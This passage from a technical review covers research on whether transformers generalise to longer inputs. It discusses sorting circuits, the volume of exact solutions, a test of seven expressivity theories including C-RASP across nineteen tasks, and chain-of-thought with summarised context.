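Even when a short program exists and the training data are suitable, models from different training runs can learn different methods. In the sorting experiment by Gatmiry and colleagues, only the models that used both attention layers could sort longer lists. This is surprising if transformers learn the shortest program, because sorting has a one-line program that works at every length.

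The models that used one layer had not learned that program exactly. To find the next number in order, they attended to about 3.6 candidates on average, and a later part of the network chose among them. In the other models, each layer attended to only about 1.5. When a random list of 16 numbers from 1 to 512 is sorted, neighbouring numbers are about 30 apart on average. In longer lists they are closer together, which makes the candidates harder to distinguish.

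In the two-layer method, the first layer usually handles numbers that are very close together. For wider gaps, it seems to give the second layer an upper limit for the next number, which narrows the search. At typical gaps, the second layer attends mainly to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

The starting parameters determined which method a model learned, since all the runs used the same data in the same order. Changing the scale of these parameters in each layer could steer training towards either method. The one-layer solutions generalised better when the task was to find the smallest number, so using more layers was not always better.

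The two-layer method worked on much longer lists even though every training list had 16 numbers, but in Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' counting task, training on a single length prevented any generalisation. Training on a range of lengths is therefore one way to rule out shortcuts, but not every task needs it.

### How many parameter settings work

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure how common solutions are by calculating the probability that a small transformer, with parameters chosen at random within fixed limits, is right on every input of length n. If this probability falls quickly as n increases, a solution for short inputs is less likely to work on long ones.

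They derived the rate for four tasks and trained one-layer models on inputs of up to 51 symbols, with 20 runs per task. The table gives the mean accuracy at 510 symbols, ten times the maximum training length. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Task | Probability that random parameters are exactly right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first symbol | stays roughly constant | 100% |
| Decide which of two symbols is more common | falls as 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
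| Give the symbol at a requested position | falls as 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| The same, with adjusted position inputs | falls as 1/n | 85.1% |
| Parity | zero for long inputs | not tested |

When the input grows from 50 to 500 symbols, the probability falls about 16-fold for finding the more common symbol and 1,000-fold for finding the symbol at a requested position. Copying by position requires the second task at every step. The attention score must peak at the requested position, wherever that is, and the effect of tiny errors in the parameters grows with the square of the position number. This gives a more exact reason for RASP-L's ban on arithmetic with positions.

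Zhu and Chiang then used the theory to change the model so that this error no longer grew with length, and accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.1%. This improvement is better evidence for the theory than the matching ranking, which had one exception. With sine-wave positions, the probability for the more common symbol falls as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy was 87.5%, higher than without positions. This exception matters because there were so few comparisons. The calculation also ignores how training searches for parameters.

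### Seven theories on nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories. For each task, they worked out whether each theory classed it as easy or hard for transformers, then trained small decoder-only models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They ran every combination of nine position encodings, three model sizes and five random seeds, which gave 135 runs per task. They counted a task as solved if at least one run scored above 90% at every size, after adjusting for guessing.

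The first number in the table is how many of 16 tasks each theory got right when predicting whether these models would generalise to longer inputs. The second is the same count for pretrained language models, out of 17 tasks. The last row gives the score for predicting failure on every task, which is not one of the seven theories.

| Theory | How it describes a transformer | Small models | Pretrained models |
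|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | counts earlier positions | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | each head attends to a single earlier position | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | circuits without majority gates | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | passes limited information from earlier to later tokens | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | circuits with majority gates | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | many machines exchanging messages | 8 | 4 |
| Always predict failure | – | 10 | 15 |

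The seventh theory, based on sensitivity, applies only to functions of bits. It was right on five of six tasks for small models and on two of seven for pretrained ones.

On the small models, C-RASP was the only theory that scored higher than predicting failure every time. It correctly classed majority as easy, and parity and binary addition as hard. The circuit theory AC⁰ classes addition as easy because a suitable circuit exists, but no run solved it at the larger sizes. In a separate test at the trained sizes, accuracy on addition varied between runs and improved with more data, which suggests that training had trouble finding a solution that the model could represent.

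Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were about brackets with limited nesting. The program described above solves this task at any length for one kind of bracket, but no trained model did. The third was about the lookup performed by an induction head, which is classed as hard in C-RASP because C-RASP programs can move information only by counting. Small models generalised on this lookup in five of the 27 combinations of encoding and size. RASP-L includes a function for it, so the informal RASP-L conjecture predicts copying by content better than C-RASP, its formal successor.

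One of C-RASP's correct predictions, that brackets with unlimited nesting are easy, has weak support because only one of the 135 runs solved that task.

None of the position encodings worked for every task. Sine-wave encodings did well at retrieving the symbol at a requested position when the range of positions was limited. Relative encodings worked for the induction-head lookup, and only models without position encoding handled unlimited nesting. None of the seven theories predicts this result, but it is consistent with the conflicting rankings of encodings in the copying experiments.

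### From small models to large ones

The results for small models carried over poorly to pretrained models. Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models a description of each task and three solved examples, and did not let them write out any reasoning. At the largest size, 128, at least one model could detect whether a symbol was present and check whether a graph contained a given connection. None solved the other tasks, including majority, which small models had learned and extended to longer inputs. Small models had failed to learn the connection check.

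A small model trains on thousands of examples of one task, while a large pretrained model has to recognise the task from a prompt and apply abilities it learned from general text. The pretrained model's tokens may also combine several digits or letters. A large transformer that fails when prompted might therefore still be able to learn the task through training. When researchers fine-tuned pretrained models, some patterns from small models carried over, such as the benefit of training on longer related tasks.

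Results also change when models write out their reasoning. GPT-5 then solved most of the task settings up to size 128, though not binary addition. Newer models added much longer numbers in Mohsenvand's tests. The seven theories cover predicting a single answer without intermediate steps, so they do not apply to this case. RASP-L can describe it, because each written token is a separate prediction and may have a short RASP-L program even if the whole task does not.

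However, long reasoning makes the context longer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained small models to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. Models that kept the whole search in context failed beyond a certain length, but models of the same size that regularly replaced earlier steps with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Larger models handled longer contexts, while higher numerical precision made almost no difference.
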